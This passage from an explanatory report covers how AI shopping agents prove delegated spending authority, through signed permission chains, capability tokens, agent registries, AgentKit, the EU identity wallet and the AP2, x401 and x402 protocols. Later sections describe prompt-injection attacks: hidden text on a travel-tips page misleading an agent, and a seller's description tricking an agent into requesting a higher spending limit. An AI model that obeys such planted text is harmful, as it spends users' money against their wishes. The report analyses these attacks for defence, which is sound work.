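| Spending limit | €150 | €140 |
| Valid for | 24 hours | 10 minutes |
| Holder may pass it on | Once | No |

The booking agent sends the rail company both permissions. The company verifies Ana's signature on the first, which contains her agent's public key. It uses that key to verify her agent's signature on the second, which contains the booking agent's public key. The booking agent then signs a challenge. Finally, the company checks the limits (138 ≤ 140 ≤ 150) and confirms that the chosen days fall within Ana's dates.

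If Ana's agent had written €200 into the permission it passed on, the agent's signature would still be valid, but the company would see that the amount exceeded €150 and refuse the order. With the OAuth token exchange, the company had to trust the login provider to make this comparison. But like OAuth tokens, the chain can't enforce a shared budget across two companies.

### Delegation Grants

In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (January 2026), Saavedra Martinez proposes a system that uses chains of this kind and keeps facts and permissions in separate documents. For example, a credential might show that Ana is a student, while a "Delegation Grant" transfers some of her authority to an agent.

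The seller's decision is a function, Verify(*C*, *π*, *Δ*, *P*, *S*), which returns true or false. *C* is the set of credentials, *π* is the proof that the agent holds the right key, and *Δ* is the chain of grants. *P* is the seller's policy, including which issuers it trusts, and *S* is the information about cancellations. Before the function runs, software called a gateway converts different formats into a common one, so the rail company could apply the same checks to tokens from a login provider.

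Saavedra Martinez built a prototype and sent it 1,200 artificial requests:

| Grants in the chain | Average time to verify | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 ms | 37 ms |
| 1 | 18 ms | 47 ms |
| 2 | 41 ms | 73 ms |
| 3 | 51 ms | 78 ms |

The chain in Ana's example has two grants, so checking it would take less than a tenth of a second. In separate tests, the prototype rejected altered signatures, widened permissions and untrusted issuers.

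A seller can also require a record of the chain on a blockchain, which makes later tampering easier to detect. In the prototype, this added 24 ms on average, but the "blockchain" was a file on the same computer, as were the keys and cancellation records. Fetching these over a network could take longer than everything the prototype measured. For one of the two credential formats, the prototype also used a placeholder instead of verifying the signature. The results show that comparing limits along a short chain is fast, but not how long a real purchase would take. Saavedra Martinez originally wanted to organise the whole system around a blockchain, but concluded that making it optional was wiser.

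### Capability tokens

A company can keep a list of who may do what, or it can let visitors bring their permission in a capability token. Anyone who holds the token can add restrictions before passing it on, but can't remove any.

Macaroons, an early design from 2014, do this with the message authentication codes that banks can use for payments. Suppose the rail company has a secret key *k* and gives Ana a token for her account with the code *t*₀ = MAC(*k*, "Ana's account"). Before giving it to her agent, Ana adds a limit and replaces the code:

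*t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, "at most €150")

Her agent does the same for the booking agent:

*t*₂ = MAC(*t*₁, "at most €140")

The booking agent receives both limits and *t*₂. To remove the €140 limit it would need *t*₁, which it can't work out from *t*₂. The company knows *k*, so it can repeat the whole calculation and check the result.

But anyone who can verify a macaroon can also forge one, because both require *k*, as Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP*. That doesn't matter if the rail company checks its own tokens, but the company couldn't safely let a travel agency check them. A newer format, Biscuit, uses public-key signatures instead, so anyone can verify a token without being able to forge one.

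Prakash built an identity system for agents on top of Biscuit. Each agent adds a signed block with narrower limits and the purpose of the task, and the last agent can add a record of the result and the cost. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and verifying a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a trial with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system added 2.35 ms, less than a thousandth of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash, its own designer, tried. However, *InterSAGE* (2026), which presents a competing design, identifies a type of attack the system would miss, in which an agent's operator widens what the agent can do.

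Subramanian and Sengupta's September 2026 proposal, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, combines narrowing with human approval. In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 budget for a trip to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500 of it, but at first the flight agent may only reserve seats. Once the user approves the whole plan, the coordinator cancels the reservation tokens and issues new ones that allow the agents to pay. A hijacked flight agent could reserve the wrong flight but couldn't buy it before the user approved the plan. Subramanian and Sengupta report no timings.

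Sellers would have to install new software to accept any of this. MacGuire (2026), in *xChk*, sees that as a disadvantage compared with ordinary logins, which thousands of applications already support. MacGuire develops a login provider and so has a stake in the matter, but the point is fair. A small rail company has little reason to install the software until many customers have the credentials.

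### Why a valid signature isn't enough

A fraudster could create a key pair, publish a DID under Ana's name, sign a €150 permission for an agent and pay with a stolen card. Every check described so far would succeed. As Prakash notes, a DID proves control of a key, but the company still needs a reason from elsewhere to trust whoever controls that key.

For a returning customer, a company can rely on the customer's existing account. If Ana registered her public key when she opened her rail account, the company knows the permission comes from the same customer. Subramanian and Sengupta expect banks and other services to work this way. This approach requires no outside issuer, but Ana would have to register her key with every company separately, and it wouldn't help a company she had never used.

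Otherwise somebody has to vouch for the key. Her university could sign a credential stating that the key belongs to one of its students, and the state could sign one that gives her name. The company has to decide which issuers to accept, because if it accepted all of them, the fraudster could set up an issuer too. For a €138 ticket, her bank might be the most useful issuer, since the company mainly wants to know that the payment won't be reversed.

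So the company still relies on an issuer, but the issuer can check Ana once and take no part in her later purchases, whereas a login provider issues a token each time. She can also use one issuer for her student status and another for her name.

### A public register of agents

Another approach is to let an agent build up a public reputation. ERC-8004, which launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, sets out three public registries that no single company controls:

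- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services.
- The reputation registry contains ratings from the agent's customers.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of the agent's work.

If an unfamiliar booking agent contacted the rail company, the company could look up the agent's ratings. These wouldn't show what Ana had allowed the agent to do, so the company would still need a permission from her.

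*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Nobody had yet launched the validation registry on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
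| Rated agents with no valid ratings left after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

An agent's owner can't rate it from the same account, but can easily open more accounts. Ratings also don't require proof of purchase. The researchers' method for spotting fakes may have flagged some honest reviewers, but the ease of cheating is reason enough not to rely on these scores. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study that also found many registrations and little real activity.

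Registrations are transferable, too. An owner could sell a well-rated agent, and the buyer could presumably replace the software and keep the ratings.

### AgentKit and human-backed agents

Fake reviewing would be harder if each person could have only one vote. In March 2026, World launched a beta of AgentKit, which builds on World ID to connect an agent to a person, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

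Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, describes how a person links an agent. Together with the developer AgentLair's (2026) account of the website's side, the process is as follows:

1. Ana verifies at an Orb and gets a World ID.
2. She registers the address of her agent's cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a public register on World's blockchain.
3. When the agent visits a site, it signs a message with the wallet's key.
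4. The site verifies the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous ID for the person behind it.
5. The site counts how often agents with that ID have used the service.

AgentLair, which provides email for agents, gives each person three free emails before charging. The search company Exa also offers free searches, and its *What is AgentKit?* explains that two agents linked to the same World ID share one allowance, so Ana could run a hundred agents without getting more free searches.

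Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that World tested the limit by giving away 500 hats, at most one to each verified person. Agents found the online shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, and people in the United States, Germany, Japan and the UK claimed all 500. This shows that the system works from start to finish, but hats aren't worth much effort to a cheat, so the giveaway is weak evidence of whether people would lend or sell their World IDs for something valuable.

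The site receives the agent's wallet address and the anonymous ID, but not Ana's name. But if AgentBook gives every site the same ID for a wallet, as these descriptions suggest, two sites could compare records and see that they share a customer. World ID's own nullifiers prevent this because they are different for each site.

Proving that a person is behind an agent also doesn't prove that the person has approved what the agent is doing. If a prompt injection made Ana's agent order a €180 ticket, the AgentKit check would still succeed, because Ana would still be the person linked to the wallet. AgentKit is useful for free trials and limited offers, but to enforce the €150 limit, the rail company would also need a signed permission.

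### The European identity wallet

The EU is preparing a credential with a much stronger issuer, the state. Its digital identity rules require every member state to offer residents at least one wallet app. Ana could use the app to store digital versions of her identity card, driving licence or education records, once the state had confirmed them against its own registers. To claim a student fare, she could present only her education record. The state decides who gets an identity credential, but Ana holds it and chooses when to use it.

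Using the wallet is voluntary. People can continue to use other forms of electronic identity, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information systems authority (RIA). The European Commission says a company that wants to accept the wallet must provide information to a national register.

The deadline is 24 December 2026, two years after the first detailed rules took effect, and most countries will miss it. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 EU members would be late. A vendor's tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), covers 37 jurisdictions, including some outside the EU. On 26 October, it listed three wallets in full operation, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet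 likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported a Latvian official's view that practically no country would be on time.

Certification is one reason for the delay. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that early in the year, the EU's cybersecurity agency wrote that no wallet had been certified and that it expected no security standard by the end of 2026. The Latvian official says the Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

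It is unclear whether the wallet will let Ana delegate authority to software. Officials describe it as a way for people to identify themselves and confirm facts about themselves, which is different from authorising an agent to buy a ticket. EU law requires the wallet to offer electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, so Ana could perhaps sign a document authorising her agent. But the rail company's software could apply her €150 limit automatically only if the document used a format it could process.

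The wallet could still help with the problem of unknown keys. If Ana used it to prove her identity when she registered her own key with the rail company, the company would know that permissions signed with that key are hers.

### How a website asks for proof

An agent also needs to find out which credentials a site wants. The identity company Proof launched a protocol for this, x401, on 25 June 2026, according to Forkast. The name refers to 401, the code that a website returns when a visitor isn't authorised. Under version 0.2.0 of Proof's *x401*, Ana's agent could claim a student fare like this:

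1. The agent requests the page for the fare.
2. The company replies with a signed request for a student credential, which can include the issuers it accepts.
3. The agent passes this request to Ana's wallet without changing it.
4. Ana approves, and the wallet produces a proof that is valid only for the rail company.
5. The agent requests the page again with the proof attached, and the company verifies it.

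The company can then give the agent a short-lived token so that Ana doesn't have to approve the same proof again. Payment is a separate step.

Many consumer AI assistants can't see the part of a web response that carries the request in step 2, because their browsing tools pass on only the text of the page. The draft includes an experimental workaround that puts a copy of the request in the page itself.

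Proof's *Introducing x401* says that agents can "prove that a real, verified human authorized their action". In version 0.2.0, that is true only if the site asks for more than the basic protocol provides. In Proof's original version, the agent identified itself in the request it wrote to the wallet, which tied the proof to that agent. The site now writes the request, and both tying the proof to an agent and providing evidence of delegation are optional. The proof in step 4 shows only that Ana agreed to share her student status, so the company would also have to request her signed permission to buy a ticket.

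A July 2026 draft published through the IETF proposes that, before acting on an agent's request, a site ask the agent for proof that its principal has given it limited authority.

Neither protocol specifies which issuers the rail company should trust. Proof's specification lets a site direct agents to suitable issuers, but requires the site to check that a credential comes from an issuer it accepts.

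### Cancelling a permission

If Ana changes her mind, she can't take back a credential she has already signed, because her agent may have copies. The rail company has to find out that it is no longer valid. Subramanian and Sengupta discuss several ways to do this:

- **Short expiry.** Each token lasts perhaps five minutes, and the agent has to keep getting new ones. An agent that watched for cheap fares all day would need 288 of them, so Ana's phone or a service acting for her would have to stay online.
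- **Checking the whole chain.** Each token refers to the one before it, and the company checks that all of them are still valid. If Ana cancels her agent's permission, the booking agent's permission stops working too. Longer chains take longer to check.
- **A cryptographic accumulator.** The issuer publishes one short value that represents all its valid tokens. Each token comes with extra data that proves it is included, and the proof fails after the issuer removes the token. This avoids publishing a list, but the cryptography is complex.

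Saavedra Martinez's prototype uses a status list published by the credentials' issuer. Each credential has a position on the list, marked 0 if it is valid and 1 if the issuer has cancelled it. A list for 100,000 credentials takes only 12.5 kilobytes. The company downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which credential the company is checking. This works well for a university with thousands of students. But if Ana published a list for her own few permissions, its host could see which companies her agents were dealing with.

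The company also has to decide how recent its copy of the list must be. If it keeps a copy for ten minutes, the agent could still buy a ticket up to ten minutes after Ana cancels its permission. If it insists on a fresh copy and the host is down, it has to refuse the sale or risk accepting a cancelled permission. Saavedra Martinez's design refuses by default. A company that checked everything offline wouldn't depend on the host, but Subramanian and Sengupta consider cancellation extremely hard or even impossible in that case.

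### Losing a key

If Ana breaks her phone, she may lose the only key that can sign a cancellation of her agent's permission, and the agent could keep using that permission until it expires. If a thief takes the phone and can unlock it, the thief can sign new permissions in her name, which short expiry dates on the old ones won't prevent.

Her options depend on her type of DID. If the identifier is the public key itself, she can't replace the key without changing her identifier, so she would have to ask every issuer for new credentials and register again with every company. With did:web:ana.example, she can publish a new key on her website and keep the identifier. But anyone who took over the website could do the same, so she depends on the company that registered her domain name. A public directory of DIDs can also let her replace the key, but then she has to trust the directory.

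She could prepare by keeping a backup key somewhere safe or by naming someone who can help her recover, as World ID now allows. Many people won't do this, and ordinary users have found wallets difficult. According to Prakash, the payments company Block gave up its DID project, Web5, in late 2024 because it couldn't make the wallet easy enough to use.

A conventional issuer has an advantage when someone loses a key. Ana can take her identity card to a public office, where the state can cancel the credentials on her old phone and issue new ones. She would still have to tell the rail company to stop accepting permissions signed with her old key.

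## How does an agent prove it may spend someone's money?

Ana can sign a permission with a €150 limit, but her agent can pay with it only if the rail company and the firms that handle the payment all understand it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives them a common format. Its central document is the mandate, a signed record of what a person has allowed an agent to buy and under what conditions. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, by comparison, shows which registered agent is shopping but not how much Ana lets it spend.

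### Roles and mandates

The current version of AP2, 0.2, divides a purchase among five roles, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. For Ana's ticket, they might look like this:

| Role | Who fills it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Ana's agent | Finds the ticket and drafts the mandates |
| Merchant | The rail company | Signs the order and checks that Ana allowed it |
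| Credential provider | The wallet company that stores Ana's card | Checks that Ana allowed the payment and releases a payment token |
| Merchant payment processor | The firm that takes card payments for the rail company | Checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the money |
| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen on Ana's phone | Shows Ana the mandates and gets her approval |

One company can fill several roles. The trusted surface must not use an AI model, because AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a possible attacker. For the same reason, ordinary code has to check the mandates, even if the rail company uses an AI agent to deal with customers.

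There are two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what Ana is buying and goes to the rail company. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the wallet company, the processor and possibly the card network. This way, the wallet company doesn't have to learn where Ana is travelling.

Either mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one finished order. An open mandate sets conditions, and the agent closes it later by finding an order that meets them.

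The first version used other names, which *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) lists as the Intent Mandate, Cart Mandate and Payment Mandate. The Intent Mandate roughly corresponds to today's open checkout mandate, and the Cart Mandate to the closed checkout mandate. That version focused on card payments with the buyer present.

### When Ana approves the final purchase

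If Ana is available when her agent finds the €138 ticket, the purchase goes like this:

1. The rail company writes out the order, including the trains and the price, and signs it.
2. The agent asks the wallet company which cards Ana can use and selects one.
3. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, and sends them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows Ana the details. She approves with her fingerprint, and it signs both mandates.
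5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet company, which checks it and returns a token for this payment.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the rail company. The company checks that Ana approved the order it signed, and asks its processor to take the payment.
7. The processor checks that the payment mandate matches the order and takes the money. It then signs a payment receipt, and the rail company signs a checkout receipt.

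Both closed mandates are tied to the order by H(*O*), a hash of the order *O* including the rail company's signature. If someone attached Ana's payment mandate to a €180 order, the hashes wouldn't match and the processor would refuse the payment. Strong customer authentication ties her approval to the amount and payee, and the hash ties it to everything else in the order, such as the trains and any refund terms.

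The wallet company could try to discover Ana's journey by hashing every ticket that costs €138. To prevent this, AP2 requires a type of signature that includes a random element, so the company can't reproduce the hash by guessing the journey.

Either Ana's phone or the agent's provider can sign her approval. For her phone to sign, an issuer that the other companies trust, such as her bank, gives her a credential with a key that the phone uses. In the second option, the provider shows her the confirmation screen and signs with the provider's own key. This is easier to set up, but the signature is then only the provider's claim that Ana agreed, so it would be weaker evidence if she and the provider later disagreed about what she had approved.

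AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary checkout can often replace this process when the buyer approves the final order. The mandates are more useful when Ana isn't there to approve it.

### When Ana sets conditions in advance

Suppose Ana has to go into a meeting before her agent has found a ticket. She can approve two open mandates first. In simplified form, they might contain:

```
Open checkout mandate
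  sellers:    Example Rail
  items:      one ticket from a list of acceptable tickets
  agent key:  the agent's public key
  expires:    in 24 hours

Open payment mandate
  maximum:    15000 cents, EUR
  payees:     Example Rail
  purchase:   hash of the open checkout mandate
  agent key:  the agent's public key
  expires:    in 24 hours
```

The purchase then goes like this:

1. Ana approves the conditions with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the open mandates.
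2. While she is in the meeting, the agent finds the €138 ticket and the rail company signs the order.
3. The agent drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. Each contains the hash of the order and a hash that ties it to the open mandate Ana approved.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet company. The company checks both signatures, confirms that the agent used the key named in Ana's mandate, and compares €138 with the €150 limit. It then releases a payment token.
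5. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the rail company, which checks that the ticket is on Ana's list.
6. The processor checks the payment mandates and the hashes, and takes the payment.

The same documents appear in both cases, apart from the open mandates. What changes is who signs:

| Document | Signer if Ana is present | Signer if Ana is absent | What it contains a hash of | Who checks it |
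|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Rail company | Rail company | – | Rail company, against its current order |
| Open checkout mandate | – | Ana | – | Rail company |
| Open payment mandate | – | Ana | Open checkout mandate | Wallet company and processor |
| Closed checkout mandate | Ana | Agent | Order, plus the open mandate if Ana is absent | Rail company |
| Closed payment mandate | Ana | Agent | Order, plus the open mandate if Ana is absent | Wallet company and processor |
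| Checkout receipt | Rail company | Rail company | Closed checkout mandate | Whoever settles a dispute |
| Payment receipt | Processor | Processor | Closed payment mandate | Whoever settles a dispute |

The €150 limit is in the payment mandate, so the rail company doesn't need to see it and can't use it to raise the price, unless it also processes its own payments. The agent should reveal only the conditions that matter to each recipient. If Ana had listed three rail companies, each could see its own name without learning about the other two.

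The wallet company is also well placed to enforce a shared budget, because payments to different rail companies would all go through it. AP2's budget condition for repeated payments requires the wallet company to add up what the agent has already spent. The €150 maximum in the example applies only to a single payment.

Ana's travel dates are harder to express. AP2's own conditions for an order cover only which sellers and items are acceptable, so her agent would have to list every suitable ticket in advance. The rail industry could define a condition for "any return journey from 8 to 14 March", but every seller would have to support it. A seller that doesn't recognise a condition has to treat it as unmet. It can then ask Ana to approve the final order herself, which is safe but would require her to leave her meeting.

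The documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples writes it as 100.50. If the agent's software wrote 15000, meaning cents, and the wallet company's software read it as euros, Ana's limit would be 15,000 euros instead of 150.

### Verifiable Intent

Ana's bank may also want to see what she approved. In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. It is a record of a customer's authorisation that shops, banks and the customer can all check.

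The record is a chain of signed credentials with up to three layers, according to the Legal Context Protocol website. The first identifies the user, the second records what the user intends, and the third records what the agent did. In revka, a software library that follows the specification, the chain has two layers if the user confirms the final purchase, and three if the user sets conditions and the agent acts alone.

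For Ana's ticket, the first layer would link her to a key, which she would use to sign the €150 limit in the second layer. The agent would add the €138 purchase in the third. The Paypers reports that when an agent acts alone, the seller can use the record to decide whether to ask the customer for further confirmation.

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that promotes passkeys, says AP2 sets out how people define their consent and how companies communicate it, while Verifiable Intent provides the evidence. In practice the two overlap a lot, since AP2's mandates are also signed evidence. But Verifiable Intent can work with other payment protocols, so Ana's bank could read the same kind of record whichever protocol her agent used.

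### The move to the FIDO Alliance

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance on 28 April 2026, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. Google released version 0.2 the same day, adding support for purchases made while the buyer is away, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

PYMNTS reports that FIDO's Payments Technical Working Group will review both contributions and develop them further. A new group will work on how people delegate actions to agents more generally. The donation lets companies other than Google and Mastercard influence the result, but it doesn't make either system a FIDO standard. Mastercard's specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, is a draft, version 0.1.

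There is a lot left to standardise. Besides common conditions for things like travel dates, the groups would need to settle:

- how one agent passes a mandate to another, such as from Ana's agent to a booking agent
- how an agent finds out which of its mandates a seller needs
- how an agent can split one open checkout mandate across several orders without buying duplicates
- how long companies keep the evidence, and how someone settling a dispute can obtain it.

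AP2 also leaves it to the agent to turn Ana's request into a mandate, the same weak point as in OAuth.

### Using a mandate twice or in the wrong place

If the rail company's reply gets lost and the agent's software automatically resends the same mandate, Ana could end up with two €138 tickets, even though nobody forged anything. A thief who copied a mandate from a log file could also try to use it with another seller.

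Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied both problems. The researchers, who work at eBay, put a checking service between the agent and the seller. It applies two remedies:

- **Context binding.** The mandate contains a hash of the task, the agent, the seller and the permitted action. The service calculates the hash again from the request it receives, and refuses the request if they differ.
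- **Single use.** Each mandate contains a one-time number, which the service accepts only once. It checks and records the number in one step, so two simultaneous requests can't both pass.

In simulations, the researchers compared these remedies with a service that checked only signatures and expiry times:

| Checks | Same mandate used again | Mandate used for another seller or task |
|---|---|---|
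| Signature and expiry only | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| With single use | Stopped | Not stopped |
| With context binding | Not stopped | Stopped |
| With both | Stopped | Stopped |

Single use alone fails in the second case because a stolen mandate may not have been used yet. With both remedies, the service stopped every attack and refused no legitimate requests. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 payments a second. Checking the signature took most of that time, and the two remedies took about 1.2 milliseconds.

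The perfect score is not very impressive, because the service only has to check whether a request repeats a recorded number. The simulation used a mock seller, so it doesn't show how the service would handle faults in a real payment system. For example, two data centres that kept separate lists and were slow to share them might each accept the same mandate. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on a consistent list.

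Their study also predates version 0.2, which added protection against reuse. Closed mandates now refer to a specific order, which deals with much of the context problem. To prevent double spending, the agent's software must not release a second closed mandate from the same open one unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. The wallet company may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require it to. Requiring the company to refuse them would be safer, since it could then stop a second payment even if an attacker controlled the agent's software.

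A shared budget also needs protection against simultaneous requests. If two agents each ask to spend €138 from a €150 budget, and the wallet company checks both requests before recording either payment, both appear to fit. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe their company's solution, which is to reserve the money first. The system would reserve €138 for the first request, leaving €12, so the second would fail. It would then issue a single-use credential valid only for the first payment.

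These checks don't help if Ana signs the wrong conditions. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one of five types of deployment. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a test system they built. Reuse of a mandate scored 6.3 or 6.7 out of 10, depending on the deployment, just below the high-risk threshold of 7.

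In one demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a buyer wants a camera for at most $50. The seller's description misleads the agent into requesting permission to spend $80, supposedly to leave room for extra charges. The buyer accepts this explanation, and the seller charges $80 with every signature valid. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and reject any maximum above the buyer's stated limit. They also recommend that the agent treat the seller's text as information about the product, never as a reason to loosen the conditions.

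### Paying per request with x402

Some purchases are too small for this much paperwork. Ana's agent might want to pay one cent for a timetable search, for example. The protocol x402, developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is named after 402, the web's code for "Payment Required". *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The agent requests the timetable data.
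2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price, the currency, the payment network and the recipient.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server, usually through a service called a facilitator, verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain.
5. The server sends the data.

Payments typically use a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to keep a steady value against an ordinary one. The agent doesn't need an account with the seller.

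The payment shows that someone who controls the wallet's key agreed to those terms, but not how many people are behind a group of agents. One person can open a thousand wallets and put money in each. If the rail company charged one cent to claim its spring fare, a reseller could claim 10,000 fares for €100. To enforce one fare per customer, the company would still need something like a personhood credential.

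An x402 payment also doesn't show that Ana approved the purchase, because the agent may control the wallet on its own. AP2 can supply proof of her approval, and its published examples include an x402 payment made while the buyer is away.

The protocol has security problems of its own. A server may respond before the blockchain settles the payment. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, tested five attacks on local systems, a public test network and live services, and found all five practical. Depending on the attack, either the seller provided a service without being paid or the buyer paid and got nothing. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* examined facilitators in real use and found that they often broke basic security rules. The remedies, similar to those for AP2, are to tie each payment to one request, accept it only once, and make sure that settlement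 succeeds.

### Disputes and refunds

If Ana disputes the purchase, the card network can use the mandates and receipts as evidence. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the checks. Whoever settles the dispute verifies the mandates, calculates the hash of the signed order again, and confirms that both mandates refer to that order. The receipts must also match the mandates. How useful this is depends on what went wrong:

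| Ana's complaint | What the signed records can show |
|---|---|
| "I was charged €180 for a €138 ticket." | The price in the order and the amount in the payment mandate |
| "The agent bought a ticket I hadn't allowed." | Whether the ticket met the conditions in her open mandate |
| "The agent misunderstood what I asked for." | What she approved, but not what she had originally told the agent |
| "The train never ran." | What the company promised, but not whether it provided it |

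*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) also makes the third complaint, that mandates are strong evidence of the facts people sign but don't show that the order matched the person's request. It also describes RAILS, a proposal in which the parties would agree on the task and its acceptance criteria in advance, and important payments would then depend on evidence of a minimum quality. This could help with the fourth complaint if the parties agreed on what counts as proof that the train ran.

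Evidence may also be missing or name the wrong company. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep their records, and Aviv and colleagues note that laws requiring deletion could force companies to destroy evidence needed later. If Ana bought through a marketplace, the mandate might name only the marketplace, even if another company set the fare and was supposed to provide the journey.

AP2's stated aim is to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish rules on liability, but it doesn't set out who bears the loss. The outcome for Ana would therefore depend on her card network's rules, her contracts and the law, and the UK is still consulting on liability for agents' payments. A valid mandate would probably make it harder for her to claim that she never authorised the purchase. If the agent had drafted the mandate badly, she might have a better claim against the agent's provider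 than against the rail company.

AP2's rules don't cover refunds either. The signed order can include the seller's refund policy, which would help Ana prove that the company had promised her a refund. The company would presumably refund a card payment in the usual way.

An x402 payment is harder to undo because it is normally final. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) argues that this suits data and small online services but not purchases that the seller has to fulfil later. It proposes holding the money in escrow, where neither side can take it on its own. Ana's €138 could stay there until the rail company issued the ticket, and return to her if it didn't. The design began with travel agencies, whose booking deadlines and fare rules make refunds complicated. Sellers would need to connect their booking systems to it.

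### How much are people using these systems?

AP2 has working example code, but it uses mock payment providers. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test for their August 2026 paper, so there is no good evidence yet of how often mandates prevent fraud or settle disputes.

Sellers can now use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard way for agents to place orders, to announce that they accept AP2 mandates. According to UCP, the feature works only if both the seller and the agent's platform support it. Mastercard said in March that it planned to add Verifiable Intent to its Agent Pay system within months.

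x402 is much further along. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that it has by far the most traffic of the agent payment protocols it covers, and the project itself reports hundreds of millions of payments. That shows software can pay for things at scale. But since one agent can make thousands of tiny payments in a day, the total doesn't show how many people use x402, or whether anyone would trust it with a €138 train ticket.

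## What if an authorised agent does the wrong thing?

Suppose Ana's agent buys a non-refundable return ticket for €138, going out on Wednesday 10 March and coming back on Friday. Ana works on Wednesdays, so she can't travel that day. The price is under €150, the dates fall in the right week, and the rail company has verified every signature.

The agent had authority to buy this ticket, but Ana didn't want it. Her permission covered any return journey from 8 to 14 March. That allows 21 pairs of travel days, not counting same-day returns, and six of them include the Wednesday. The company can check that a ticket is one of the 21, but it can't tell from her permission which six are useless to her.

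### Vague instructions, mistakes and prompt injection

Ana may not have mentioned Wednesday. The seller can also cause such a misunderstanding. Writing about public services, the trade association techUK (2026) warns that poor or outdated data can lead an authorised agent to take "the wrong action in good faith". If the rail company called a fare "Flex" without stating that it was non-refundable, even a careful agent could misunderstand the terms.

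Or perhaps Ana did mention Wednesday, and the agent made a mistake. It might have lost the detail during a long search or misread her calendar.

The third possibility is prompt injection. An attacker might hide text in a page of travel tips to tell AI agents that only Wednesday fares are refundable. The attacker doesn't need Ana's password or key, because her agent already has her authority when it reads the page. If her agent then hands the purchase to a booking agent, it may pass on the false information along with a valid permission.

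The rail company receives the same order in all three cases, signed with the same key, so checking the agent's identity doesn't help. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can change an agent's instructions without changing the underlying model. They list checking an agent's intent among the problems that no current technology solves.

Nearly half of the attacks that Hossain and colleagues tested on agents succeeded when no monitor was checking the agent. The researchers designed these attacks themselves, so the success rate doesn't measure how often customers encounter one. If an agent read 20 pages per purchase, one page in 10,000 contained an attack and 45% of attacks worked, about 900 purchases in a million would go wrong, in addition to those affected by ordinary mistakes.

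### The Know Your Agent checks

In his August 2026 briefing, Loosemore recommends three checks on every request that matters. For Ana's ticket, they would work like this:

1. **Who sent this?** The company verifies the operator's signature and refuses a request without one.
2. **What did the person allow?** It checks that Ana's permission covers this exact purchase and that she hasn't cancelled it or let it expire.
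3. **What are the company's own limits?** It applies its spending caps and list of allowed actions, and asks Ana again before anything unusual or irreversible.

If all three succeed, the company sells the ticket and sends Ana a receipt. Otherwise it refuses and gives a reason.

The Wednesday ticket passes the first two checks. The third can catch it if the company treats a non-refundable fare as irreversible and asks Ana to confirm "Wednesday 10 March, no refund". She might still approve it without reading, as many people do when they see a lot of prompts.

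The first check works only for agents that identify themselves, because the company can't refuse every customer who lacks an operator's signature. Loosemore therefore wants organisations to prepare for undeclared agents too by putting limits on the action itself. The rail company could ask for confirmation of every non-refundable fare above a certain price, whoever seems to be buying it.

### Limiting the damage

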